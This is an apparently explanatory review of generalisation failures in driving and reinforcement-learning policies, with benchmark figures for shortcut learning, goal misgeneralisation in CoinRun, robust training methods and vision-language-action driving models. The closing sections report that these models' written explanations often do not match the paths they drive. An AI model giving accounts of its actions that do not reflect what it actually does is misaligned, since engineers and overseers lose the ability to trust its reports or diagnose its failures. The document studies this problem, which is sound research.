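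For self-driving cars, the newer result makes long trips less worrying than the 2010 bound suggests, because one network makes every decision. But it assumes training can find a policy equivalent to the expert, which may not hold if a human driver reacts to a siren that the car's cameras cannot record. The result also limits only the average penalty per trip. As with Model A, that average can stay low even if the car fails at every fire hose.

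### Causal confusion

More information can make a cloned policy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which two networks with the same design learn from the same driver. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both have low training error. On the road, the network trained with the dashboard covered brakes for pedestrians, but the other does not, because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

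Braking when the brake light is on works almost perfectly in the recordings, because braking lasts for many frames and a lit light in one frame nearly always means that the driver is still braking in the next. Once the policy has control, the light comes on only if the policy brakes, so a policy that waits for the light never starts braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the expert's braking and the lit light. The brake light is a shortcut like those in the previous section, except that the policy's own behaviour breaks the correlation. A test on held-back recordings cannot expose the shortcut, because the expert does the braking in them.

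A car's recent path can carry the same information as the light, since a car that has been slowing down will probably keep slowing down. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game, comparing two policies that were identical except that one received the car's past positions. The policy with this history predicted held-back actions better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when the policies drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied widely, but the policy with the history also needed more than twice as many human interventions.

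De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to test which parts of the input influence the expert. They divide the input into factors and train one network to drive with any subset of them hidden. Ten factors give 1,024 subsets. The researchers then let versions of the policy with different factors hidden act and compare their rewards, or ask the expert about the situations where the versions disagree most. They report needing far fewer expert answers than DAgger. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses human demonstrators' gaze records to encourage the network to rely on the traffic light rather than the dashboard. Both methods need information that ordinary driving logs lack.

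### Overfitting to the training environments

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and reward, usually in simulation. The policy practises in situations that its own actions produce, which removes much of the mismatch that makes errors compound. When it trains in simulation, it encounters only situations that the simulator can produce.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many different training environments a policy needs in order to generalise. They built CoinRun, a video game in which a character must pass obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right of a level. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train policies on any number of levels and test them on new ones from the same generator. Every policy trained for 256 million time steps. The table gives the percentage of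 levels completed.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks nearly mastered those levels but failed a third of new ones from the same distribution. More practice on the same levels would not have revealed the problem. In a maze game, Cobbe and colleagues still found a gap after training on 16,000 mazes, with scores of 99.19% on the training mazes and 87.49% on new ones. Adding random actions during training improved results on new levels, as did several standard methods against overfitting. For simulated driving, these results suggest that the number of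 distinct streets and traffic situations matters as well as the number of miles, since a policy trained for a billion miles on 100 streets could still depend on those streets.

### Skilled behaviour towards the wrong goal

In the usual levels of the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and going right earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The character still avoided monsters and crossed gaps, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where a policy keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it had a different objective from the one training rewarded.

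Several rules could explain why the character runs to the right, including "go to the end wall". To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the character reached the wall, it went through and kept going. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

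In another test, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The trained policy then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way. As with the stars and moons, training left open which cue mattered, so neither choice is wrong in itself. The experiment shows that a correct reward function does not settle what a policy will do when two cues that appeared together in training appear separately.

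A model can also learn to pursue a step towards the intended goal instead of the goal itself. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it used keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening them. The mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the mazes instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still made detours to collect keys it could not use.

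More varied training helps if it separates the cues. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the policy to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that learned to pursue the coin while continuing to train in the altered levels without any reward information from them. To do the same for a car, engineers would have to know which scenes to alter. If every simulated fire scene had its clear lane on the left, a policy could learn to pass on the left instead of following the firefighter's signals. It would still drive smoothly, so a monitor that looks for erratic driving would not detect the problem.

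### Why a new environment is partly hidden

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that standard RL optimises the wrong objective when a policy will face new environments. They imagine a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map correctly in the training zoos, so training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of maps correctly in new zoos, looking through the windows is the better strategy there, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

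The map shows where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the ordinary sense. But limited training leaves several ways of reading a new map open, and the robot cannot observe which one is right. Ghosh and colleagues express this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the current observation leaves out something relevant. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that more data would reduce. Here the hidden item is which of many possible environments M, all consistent with the training data D, the policy is in. If the prior beliefs about M are right, the expected reward at test time is

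J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

which is the average reward over those environments, weighted by their probability given the data. Standard RL instead finds the best policy for a single environment built from the training examples.

The best policy under this average can use what happens during an attempt. Ghosh and colleagues trained a policy to name the clothing item in an image, with unlimited tries and a penalty for each wrong guess. The policy trained with standard RL kept repeating the same wrong answer, because its first answer had always been right in training. Suppose the data make "shirt" 80% likely and "coat" 20%. A policy that always answers "shirt" never finishes in one case out of five. A policy that tries "shirt" and then "coat" makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. A policy that can't remember its earlier guesses does best by choosing at random in proportion to the square roots of the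 probabilities. It then picks "shirt" two times in three and averages 0.8 wrong guesses.

A car can similarly slow down, edge forward for a better view or try another route when its first attempt fails. A policy trained on a fixed set of streets gains little from these actions once it has learned what to do on each street, so training may remove them. Choosing actions at random does not restore them, because the right amount of caution depends on how uncertain the situation is.

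Ghosh and colleagues tested a practical approximation called LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. They trained it on 200 levels from each of four games in Procgen, a set of games with generated levels that includes CoinRun. On new levels, LEEP did better than PPO, a standard RL method, in three games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 maze levels, PPO ended up worse than the random policy it had started from, but LEEP did not. Four policies only roughly approximate the full set of environments consistent with the data, and the games are far simpler than street driving.

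### Closed-loop training for driving

Driving researchers often combine imitation with RL, because each supplies something that the other lacks. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco to train a policy at Waymo with the objective

expected total reward + λ · (log-probability of the human drivers' actions)

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward is simple. It penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road edge, and leaves the rest of good driving to imitation. In situations that the recordings cover, both terms guide the policy. In unfamiliar ones the recordings offer little, and the reward dominates.

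The researchers trained a separate model to predict which ten-second recordings would lead to a collision or near miss if a Waymo planner drove them again in simulation, and used this difficulty score as a stand-in for rarity. On the hardest recordings, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or leaving the road) than imitation alone and 40% fewer than RL alone, which swerved and accelerated abruptly. When trained only on the hardest 1% of recordings, imitation performed much worse, but the combined method did not. This supports the idea that a reward can partly replace missing examples, at least for dangers that the reward measures. Here, the reward penalised closeness to vehicles and road edges but did not cover hoses or hand signals.

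Other road users in this simulation replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car. Lu and colleagues kept recordings short and used imitation to hold the car near its original path, so that the replay stayed plausible. In self-play, copies of a learning policy drive many vehicles at once, so traffic responds to each action and the car does not have to stay near a recorded path. The policies can encounter near-collisions that a real fleet would rarely record, and they can learn from reward alone, without human driving data. But copies of one policy may settle on habits that human drivers do not share, for example in how small a gap to accept when merging.

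Few studies test a driving policy in closed loop on types of road missing from its training. Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues did so in a simulator based on the Italian city of Parma (*Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). In flow matching, a network moves a simple starting point, in a few steps, towards an output resembling the training data. Here the output is 3.2 seconds of acceleration and steering commands. The car carries out only the first command and then plans again, 20 times a second, while the other vehicles react to it.

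The policy learned from about 35 hours of simulated driving on city streets and roundabouts, at an average speed of 23 km/h. Its test included unseen city locations and highways with speeds of up to 90 km/h.

| | Familiar scenarios | Unseen scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 3.75% | 2.75% |
| Episodes entirely on the drivable area | 93.75% | 98% |
| Average share of route completed | 98.12% | 98.32% |

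Unfamiliarity may still have harmed the car's driving, even though it scored better on unseen scenarios. Ceresini and colleagues explain that highways have fewer tight turns and close encounters, and they saw the car struggle more to stay centred in its lane at high speed. Aggressive driving by other simulated vehicles caused most collisions. The reported collision rate of 2.75% also does not fit the described set-up, because the unseen test had only 100 episodes and the rate should be a whole percentage.

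The policy received an overhead drawing with layers for obstacles, drivable area, route and traffic rules, which the simulator supplied without sensor errors. Roads that look different to a camera can look much alike in such a drawing, and the researchers suggest this is one reason the policy transferred so well. The drawing might show a hose as an obstacle, but its layers omit a firefighter's gesture, as do the boxes and labels in a modular system.

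## Training methods meant to extend generalisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the examples engineers collected. Engineers can change the objective or the examples to improve results on rare or unfamiliar inputs.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss on whichever group of examples the model handles worst. Engineers first divide the training data into groups, such as streets with and without a fire hose. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, then look for the model parameters θ that achieve

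min_θ max_g E_g[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

where E_g is the average over group g. Model A, which fails at every hose, has a worst-group error of 100%, and Model B has one of 10%. This objective therefore selects Model B, where ordinary training selected Model A.

During training, each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At every step the algorithm draws an example, multiplies its group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights. It then adjusts the network using the example's gradient multiplied by the group's weight. If η is 0.1, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight by 22% before rescaling, and a loss of 0.1 raises it by 1%. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence over training until their losses fall.

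Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can classify most of the images from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

| Training method | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
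|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and size adjustment | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The penalty discourages large numbers inside the network, which makes it harder to memorise individual images. Without it, a large network can fit all 56 rare images perfectly, so every group's training loss is close to zero and group DRO has almost nothing to correct. On a second dataset, of celebrity faces, group DRO with standard settings did no better than ordinary training, at 41.1% on the worst group. When the penalty prevents a perfect fit, the network gets some training images wrong, and group DRO reduces the tendency of ordinary training to concentrate those errors in the rare group.

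The size adjustment adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the engineers choose. A network is more likely to overfit a small group, so the adjustment makes training focus more on that group. A group of 56 images receives ten times the adjustment of a group of 5,600.

A simpler method is to show the model rare examples more often. On Waterbirds this works nearly as well as group DRO, reaching 88.0% on the worst group against 91.4% in a comparison with more tuning. But on a task of judging whether two sentences contradict each other, it scored 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% for ordinary training and well below the 77.7% for group DRO.

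Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, but not on the inputs the model sees once it is in use. Engineers have to think of a shortcut before they can define a group for it. For example, if they suspect that a model recognises firefighters by their engine, they can make "firefighter without an engine" a group. Each group also needs enough examples. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds dataset, whereas each of the 30 rarest classes in SearchAD, the search through eleven driving datasets, appears in less than 0.08% of the images.

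### Looking for stable relationships

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to remove shortcuts without anyone having to name them. It requires data from several environments, such as different cities, and searches for features whose relation to the correct answer is the same in all of them. Suppose a fire engine appears behind 90% of the firefighters in one city's recordings and 80% in another's. The engine helps identify firefighters in both cities, but not equally well, so the best rule that uses it differs between them, whereas a rule based on the uniform could be the best in both.

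Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, divide a model into a part Φ that extracts features and a classifier w that turns the features into an answer. Training minimises the total risk over the environments e,

Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for those features in every environment separately. This condition is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a new training problem for each environment. The practical version fixes w at 1 and minimises

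Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · |slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1|²]

The slope shows whether scaling the model's output up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, a different classifier would do better there, and the training objective adds a penalty weighted by λ.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can score at most 75%. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training scored 17.1% in the test and IRM scored 66.9%. A model given the images in greyscale scored 73.0%.

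Later work found that this success depends on favourable conditions. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove that in a simple linear setting, IRM finds the right rule if there are more training environments than unstable features, but relies on unstable features if there are fewer. A camera image could contain thousands of such features, and few companies could label data from thousands of distinct environments. They also show that a non-linear model can satisfy IRM's practical objective almost perfectly, look stable in training, and still behave like an ordinarily trained model in a sufficiently different environment.

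The practical version of IRM can also select a worse model than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs. The first matches the label 90% of the time in both training environments and in the test. The second matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test. The ideal form of IRM has a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version. These losses are calculated assuming unlimited data, so collecting more would not help.

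*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, reports that performance also falls sharply when the misleading feature is strongly linked to the label. In the extreme case, a fire engine stands behind every firefighter in both cities. The engine then looks as stable as the uniform, so comparing the cities cannot reveal the shortcut.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, an extension of invariant risk minimisation that uses additional information about each example to infer the environments. This removes the need to label environments, but the examples must still contain the variation that separates a shortcut from the intended rule.

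### Widening the inputs

Data augmentation crops, recolours, blurs or otherwise alters training images while keeping their labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes it as "feature removal". If the training images show firefighters in many random colours, colour no longer predicts the label, so the network has to use other features.

The engineer therefore decides which features to remove, and a poor choice can remove one that matters. Strong colour changes may help a model recognise vans of any colour but damage its ability to tell a red light from a green one. Mirroring a street scene reverses the correct steering and puts traffic on the wrong side of the road. The benefits also do not always carry over to other tasks. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites one study in which training with added blur helped on real blurry photographs,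 and another in which a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images.

Domain randomisation applies the same principle in a simulator. Engineers randomly vary properties such as lighting, surface textures, object positions and road friction, over a range wide enough that the real world should resemble another variation. Placing CoinRun's coin at random in a few training levels was a small example of this, and it worked because the researchers knew which property to vary.

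### Comparisons under equal conditions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that some published gains came from unequal conditions, such as weaker baselines or settings chosen using test data. They built DomainBed, a shared benchmark for comparing nine training methods on seven image datasets, and trained 45,900 networks. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained each network on all but one domain and tested it on the one left out.

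Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best specialised method, CORAL, averaged 67.2% by making the statistics of the network's features match across domains. IRM averaged 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on the four datasets where the researchers compared them. The researchers attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and note that other methods might also improve with these changes.

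On the coloured digits, IRM's advantage over ordinary training depended on how the settings were chosen. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings using held-back data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used data from the test domain instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM can therefore learn the stable rule, but only with settings that an engineer can't identify without data from the new domain.

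One objection to DomainBed is that some of its tasks are unrealistic. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask why a network trained on photographs should recognise cartoons, when anyone who needed this could collect some labelled cartoons. Koh and colleagues' WILDS addresses this by using ten datasets in which the shifts come from real applications. The table covers three of them. "Familiar data" means held-back examples from the training conditions, with results averaged over all groups.

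| | Familiar data, ordinary training | Shifted data, ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides, new hospital (accuracy) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals in wildlife photographs, new camera sites (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Toxic online comments, worst group (accuracy) | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

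Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications into one score per species and gives every species equal weight. In the hospital test, accuracy varied by about six points between repeated runs of the same method, so the gap between ordinary training and group DRO is not meaningful. The 23-point fall is much larger than this variation, though some of it may be because the new hospital's slides are harder to read.

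Group DRO does help with the comments, where the groups are defined by the demographic identities mentioned. As in Waterbirds, every test group also appears in the training data, so the method can give more weight to the right examples. It can't do this for a new hospital or camera site, because the training data has no examples from there. In driving, it could plausibly help with overturned lorries that appear in a few recordings, but not with an object that appears in none.

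Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large performance drops for WILDS, so it does not show how common such drops are. They left out a driving dataset because its drop was too small. A model trained on street images from New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. But it only had to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses and pedestrians, appeared in each image. The researchers note that earlier studies found worse results at night when models had to outline objects or draw boxes around them, which is closer to what a car needs.

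### Pretraining

Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. DomainBed already used it on a modest scale, since most of its networks started from a standard image classifier. Much larger datasets of images and text from the web probably include cartoons and sketches, so a high DomainBed score may no longer show that a model pretrained on them can handle a new domain. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) examines this problem.

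A 2026 driving test suggests that pretraining alone is not enough. *OpenLongTail* tested two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that builds on vision-language pretraining, in simulations of rare events such as work zones and unusual vehicles. The collision rate was 58.8% for Alpamayo R1, released in 2025, and 61.1% for the later Alpamayo 1.5. The simulator builds its camera images from 3D reconstructions of real scenes, so slight differences from real images may have caused some of the collisions.

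### Mining a fleet's recordings

Engineers can also search for more examples of the situations that a model handles badly. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, receives daily uploads from more than eight million vehicles. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a tool called Meteor that takes a failure, such as an object on the road that the model missed, and proposes a cause, such as that the model misses low objects that blend into the road. Meteor searches the recordings for similar scenes and checks whether the model fails there too. If so, those scenes become training data. A second tool, Genario, generates versions of the scene with different objects, weather and light, which amounts to domain randomisation applied to a known weakness.

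Mobileye gives no performance figures, and there is reason to doubt the search step. Meteor finds scenes through written descriptions, and models that searched this way did poorly on SearchAD, especially with small objects. Mobileye's system may well be better, but low objects that blend into the road are hard for any such search to find. The company also says it does not pursue "black swan" events, combinations of conditions so rare that they will essentially never recur.

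### Generating the missing camera views

Dashboard cameras record many rare events, but only from the front, while many driving policies need video from several synchronised cameras. OpenLongTail takes one front-facing video and generates the other views that a particular car's cameras might have recorded.

The system first estimates the camera's path in metres and smooths out the jitter. It then estimates the distance to each point in the image and uses these distances to project the visible points into the missing views. The side cameras partly overlap with the front one, so they can use the same moment of video. The rear cameras do not, so the system uses an earlier moment, when the road now behind the car was still in front of it. A video generator fills in the rest, producing the five missing views in a fixed order so that later views can match earlier ones.

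To measure the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned Alpamayo R1 on different data and tested it in closed loop. The policy takes the real front view, a zoomed-in part of it, and left and right views that were either real or generated. The rare events came from a collection NVIDIA released and, in the last two rows, also from Waymo's dataset of difficult scenes.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Average simulator score | Collision rate |
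|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random recordings | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random recordings and NVIDIA events, generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random recordings and NVIDIA events, real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| As above with Waymo events, generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |
| As above with Waymo events, real side views | 0.736 | 5.6% |

The random recordings accounted for 0.182 of the 0.214 points gained with generated views. They presumably contain few rare events, so this part of the gain probably reflects better general driving or a better fit to the test. The rare events added 0.032 with generated side views, about two-thirds of the 0.048 they added with real ones, without the cost of a multi-camera car.

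These differences come from very few cases. OpenLongTail reports simulating 53 events, but the averages and collision rates in its results fit a set of 18 scenarios, of which only two involve cyclists and two are in work zones. If there were 18, the fall in the collision rate from 11.1% to zero means that two fewer scenarios ended in a collision.

### Whether generated data can contain anything new

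A common objection to generated training data is that it covers only what its makers can already imagine or its generator can already represent. This is largely true of scenes that engineers specify by hand, as in FPD-Drive. The objection also applies to Genario, which varies failures that Mobileye has already found. Such variations can still teach a model more than anyone specified. Training on a hose in 500 combinations of light, road surface and position may lead the model to recognise hoses in general, although someone has to think of including hoses first. Self-play can produce encounters that nobody scripted, within the limits of the simulator.

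The objection is weaker against OpenLongTail, because the rare event in the front view really happened. If a dashboard camera recorded a rolling roadblock, nobody had to imagine one. The data is limited to events that a camera recorded and whose video someone then selected.

The results with Waymo's events show this limit. Adding these events with generated side views raised the score for uncommon vehicles from 0.717 to 0.765 but lowered it for complex junctions from 0.747 to 0.699. OpenLongTail attributes the fall to what the two collections contain. NVIDIA's has 62 examples of a worker or police officer directing traffic, and Waymo's has none. NVIDIA's also has 671 examples of cones or closures that override the lane markings, compared with 52 in Waymo's. The score for complex junctions fell by a similar amount with real side views, from 0.743 to 0.691, so the generator was not the main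 cause. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few scenarios, but it fits the earlier point about averages, because adding ordinary junctions makes the officer's hand signals a smaller share of the training data.

The generator can also omit the cause of a driver's action. Suppose a driver brakes for an ambulance approaching from the left, outside the front camera's view. Because the ambulance isn't in the footage, the generator will probably fill the left view with an ordinary street. The recording still shows the car braking, so the policy learns to brake at an empty junction or to link the braking to something irrelevant in the front view. An engineer could filter out recordings in which the driver reacts to nothing visible, but that would discard some of the emergencies the policy most needs to learn from.

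## Driving models built on pretrained vision-language models

A vision-language model learns to produce text about pictures by training on a very large collection of images and text, much of it from the web. Engineers can turn it into a vision-language-action (VLA) model by training it further on driving recordings until it outputs a path for the car. They hope this model will bring knowledge that driving logs lack. A fleet may have few recordings of a fire hose lying across a road, but the web has driving handbooks, photographs of fire crews and news reports about cars that drove over hoses. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) argue that this knowledge is most valuable in rare, safety-critical situations. NVIDIA, which makes chips and publishes open driving models, argues that rare events call for reasoning about cause and effect as well as detecting objects and predicting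 their motion.

If they are right, pretraining supplies the outside assumptions that a learning method needs to handle situations missing from its driving data. But that knowledge must also affect the path the car takes, and it may not, even when the model can explain in words why nobody should drive over a hose.

### From camera images to a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLA model that writes a short explanation before it plans. On the road, it works in three steps:

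1. An encoder turns two seconds of images from a wide and a telephoto front camera into tokens, the units of data that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes a grid of 16 by 10, or 160 tokens. The car's recent motion becomes tokens too.
2. A pretrained vision-language model, the backbone, reads these tokens and writes about 40 tokens of text. The text states a driving decision and its causes, such as moving right to avoid construction barriers.
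3. A smaller network reads the backbone's internal representation of the images, motion and text. It uses flow matching to produce 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second, and a formula for vehicle motion converts them into a path.

Training also has three stages. In the first, the model learns to predict human drivers' paths from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. In the second, it trains on 700,000 clips with written explanations, most of them generated by other AI models. To keep later events out of the explanations, human annotators list the causes of a decision after seeing only the two seconds before it. They then watch what the driver did next and choose the decision from a fixed list.

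The last stage is RL. The model generates several explanations and paths for each scene, and each one earns a reward r. A larger model grades the explanation from 0 to 5, a rule-based check gives 1 if the explanation matches the path and 0 if it does not, and a third part of the reward favours smooth, collision-free paths close to the human driver's. Output i then receives the weight

exp(β(r_i − r̄)) / Σ_j exp(β(r_j − r̄))

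where r̄ is the group's average reward and β sets how strongly training favours the best outputs. With two outputs, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1, the weights are 73% and 27%. Training makes highly weighted outputs more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its supervised version.

Poutine is simpler. Rowe and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, to write the path as text, giving five positions one second apart. The training data was 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours from WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of difficult scenes. A larger Qwen model wrote the explanations, given the path the driver took. The reinforcement learning stage used fewer than 500 scenes in which people had rated alternative paths.

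### What the comparisons isolate

Rowe and colleagues tested several versions on Waymo's difficult scenes before the RL stage. Scores range from 4 to 10 and depend on how closely a path matches paths that people rated highly.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen without driving training | 5.59 |
| Japanese driving only | 7.74 |
| Waymo scenes only | 7.95 |
| Both, without explanations in training | 7.94 |
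| Both, with explanations in training | 8.12 |
| Same model, writing an explanation before each path | 8.08 |
| The human driver's path | 8.13 |

A model with only web pretraining drives poorly. Training it on explanations adds 0.18 points, but having it write them out while driving adds nothing. Rowe and colleagues therefore dropped the written reasoning for the RL stage. That stage raised the score on Waymo's separate test set from 7.91 to 7.99, the best in the company's 2025 challenge. Every version in the table started from a pretrained network, so the comparison cannot show how much of the final score comes from the web data.

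The main Alpamayo R1 experiment also tests the effect of reasoning rather than pretraining. NVIDIA fine-tuned versions of one model on the same clips and measured the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of six proposed paths. On difficult clips, the error was 0.994 m for a version that output only paths, 0.928 m for one that first named its manoeuvres, and 0.868 m for one that wrote full explanations. About half the gain therefore came from naming the manoeuvre without giving causes. On a broader set of clips, full explanations reduced the error by only 5%, from 0.834 m to 0.794 m.

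In 75 simulated scenes, the version with explanations left the road in 11% of cases (roughly eight scenes), compared with 17% (roughly thirteen) for the path-only version. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error. The other traffic replayed recorded movements. NVIDIA excluded events in which the car was more than 4 m from the recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable there, so the results may omit some of the worst departures.

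The 2026 successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, compared with 10 billion for Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* dates the release of its weights to August 2026. On 1,434 difficult clips, NVIDIA reports an error of 0.911 m for the new model and 0.916 m for the old one. The closed-loop score improved more, from 1.37 ± 0.10 to 1.50 ± 0.13 over 913 scenes. On NVIDIA's test of written driving reasoning, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored higher than Alpamayo 2 Super (0.502 against 0.433).

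In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared models from several developers on a dataset of recorded rare scenes, including accidents, road closures and bad weather, that none of the models had trained on. Alpamayo 2 averaged 5.06 out of 10 and Alpamayo 1.5 averaged 4.69, ahead of two standard end-to-end models at 3.29 and 3.52. AutoVLA, which also writes out its reasoning, scored 3.13. These models differ in size and training data as well as in whether they reason. When Wagner and colleagues hid the written reasoning from the part that produces the path, Alpamayo 2 and Alpamayo 1.5 scored slightly higher, at 5.10 and 4.81, so the text itself does not explain their lead.

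### Reasoning that does not match the path

NVIDIA encountered this problem while training Alpamayo R1. After supervised training, the explanation matched the path in 62% of cases according to the rule-based check. Rewarding only the quality of explanations raised their average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 but lowered the match rate to 53%. Adding the reward for consistency raised the match rate to 85% and reduced the error of the model's most likely path from 2.19 m to 1.92 m.

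That 85% comes from the same kind of check that training rewarded, and agreement was much lower in outside tests of the Alpamayo family. Wagner and colleagues compared the steering and acceleration described in the text with the planned path. Every described action matched in 14% of scenes for Alpamayo 2 and in 50% for the most consistent of ten models. Counted individually, 56% of Alpamayo 2's described actions matched.

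Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, rewrote models' explanations, for example replacing "stop for the pedestrian" with a statement that the road was clear, and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase and compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the stated decision moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. For the released Alpamayo R1, which they say had no RL stage, two of the three kinds of rewrite had an effect of about 3% or less. RL therefore seems to have strengthened the link between text and path, but the link remains weak. A likely reason, described in *VLADriveBench* (2026), is that the part that produces the path receives the image features as well as the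 text, so it can work largely without using the text.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the car ended up on the side the model named when it wrote "left" or "right". It did in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, which is no better than chance. The test may understate Alpamayo's consistency, because its explanations include small shifts within a lane. A car that moves slightly left on a road bending right can still finish to the right of its original heading.

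When a model's text and path disagree, which one is better depends on the model. For eight of the ten models, Wagner and colleagues got better driving by carrying out the stated actions with a simple model of vehicle motion than by following the path. When AutoVLA's text and path disagreed and one scored higher, the text was better in 86% of cases, so it contained useful knowledge that the path did not reflect. For Alpamayo 2, the text was better in only 38% of such cases. Whichever is better, an engineer who relies on the text to find out why a car hit something could be looking at the wrong cause.

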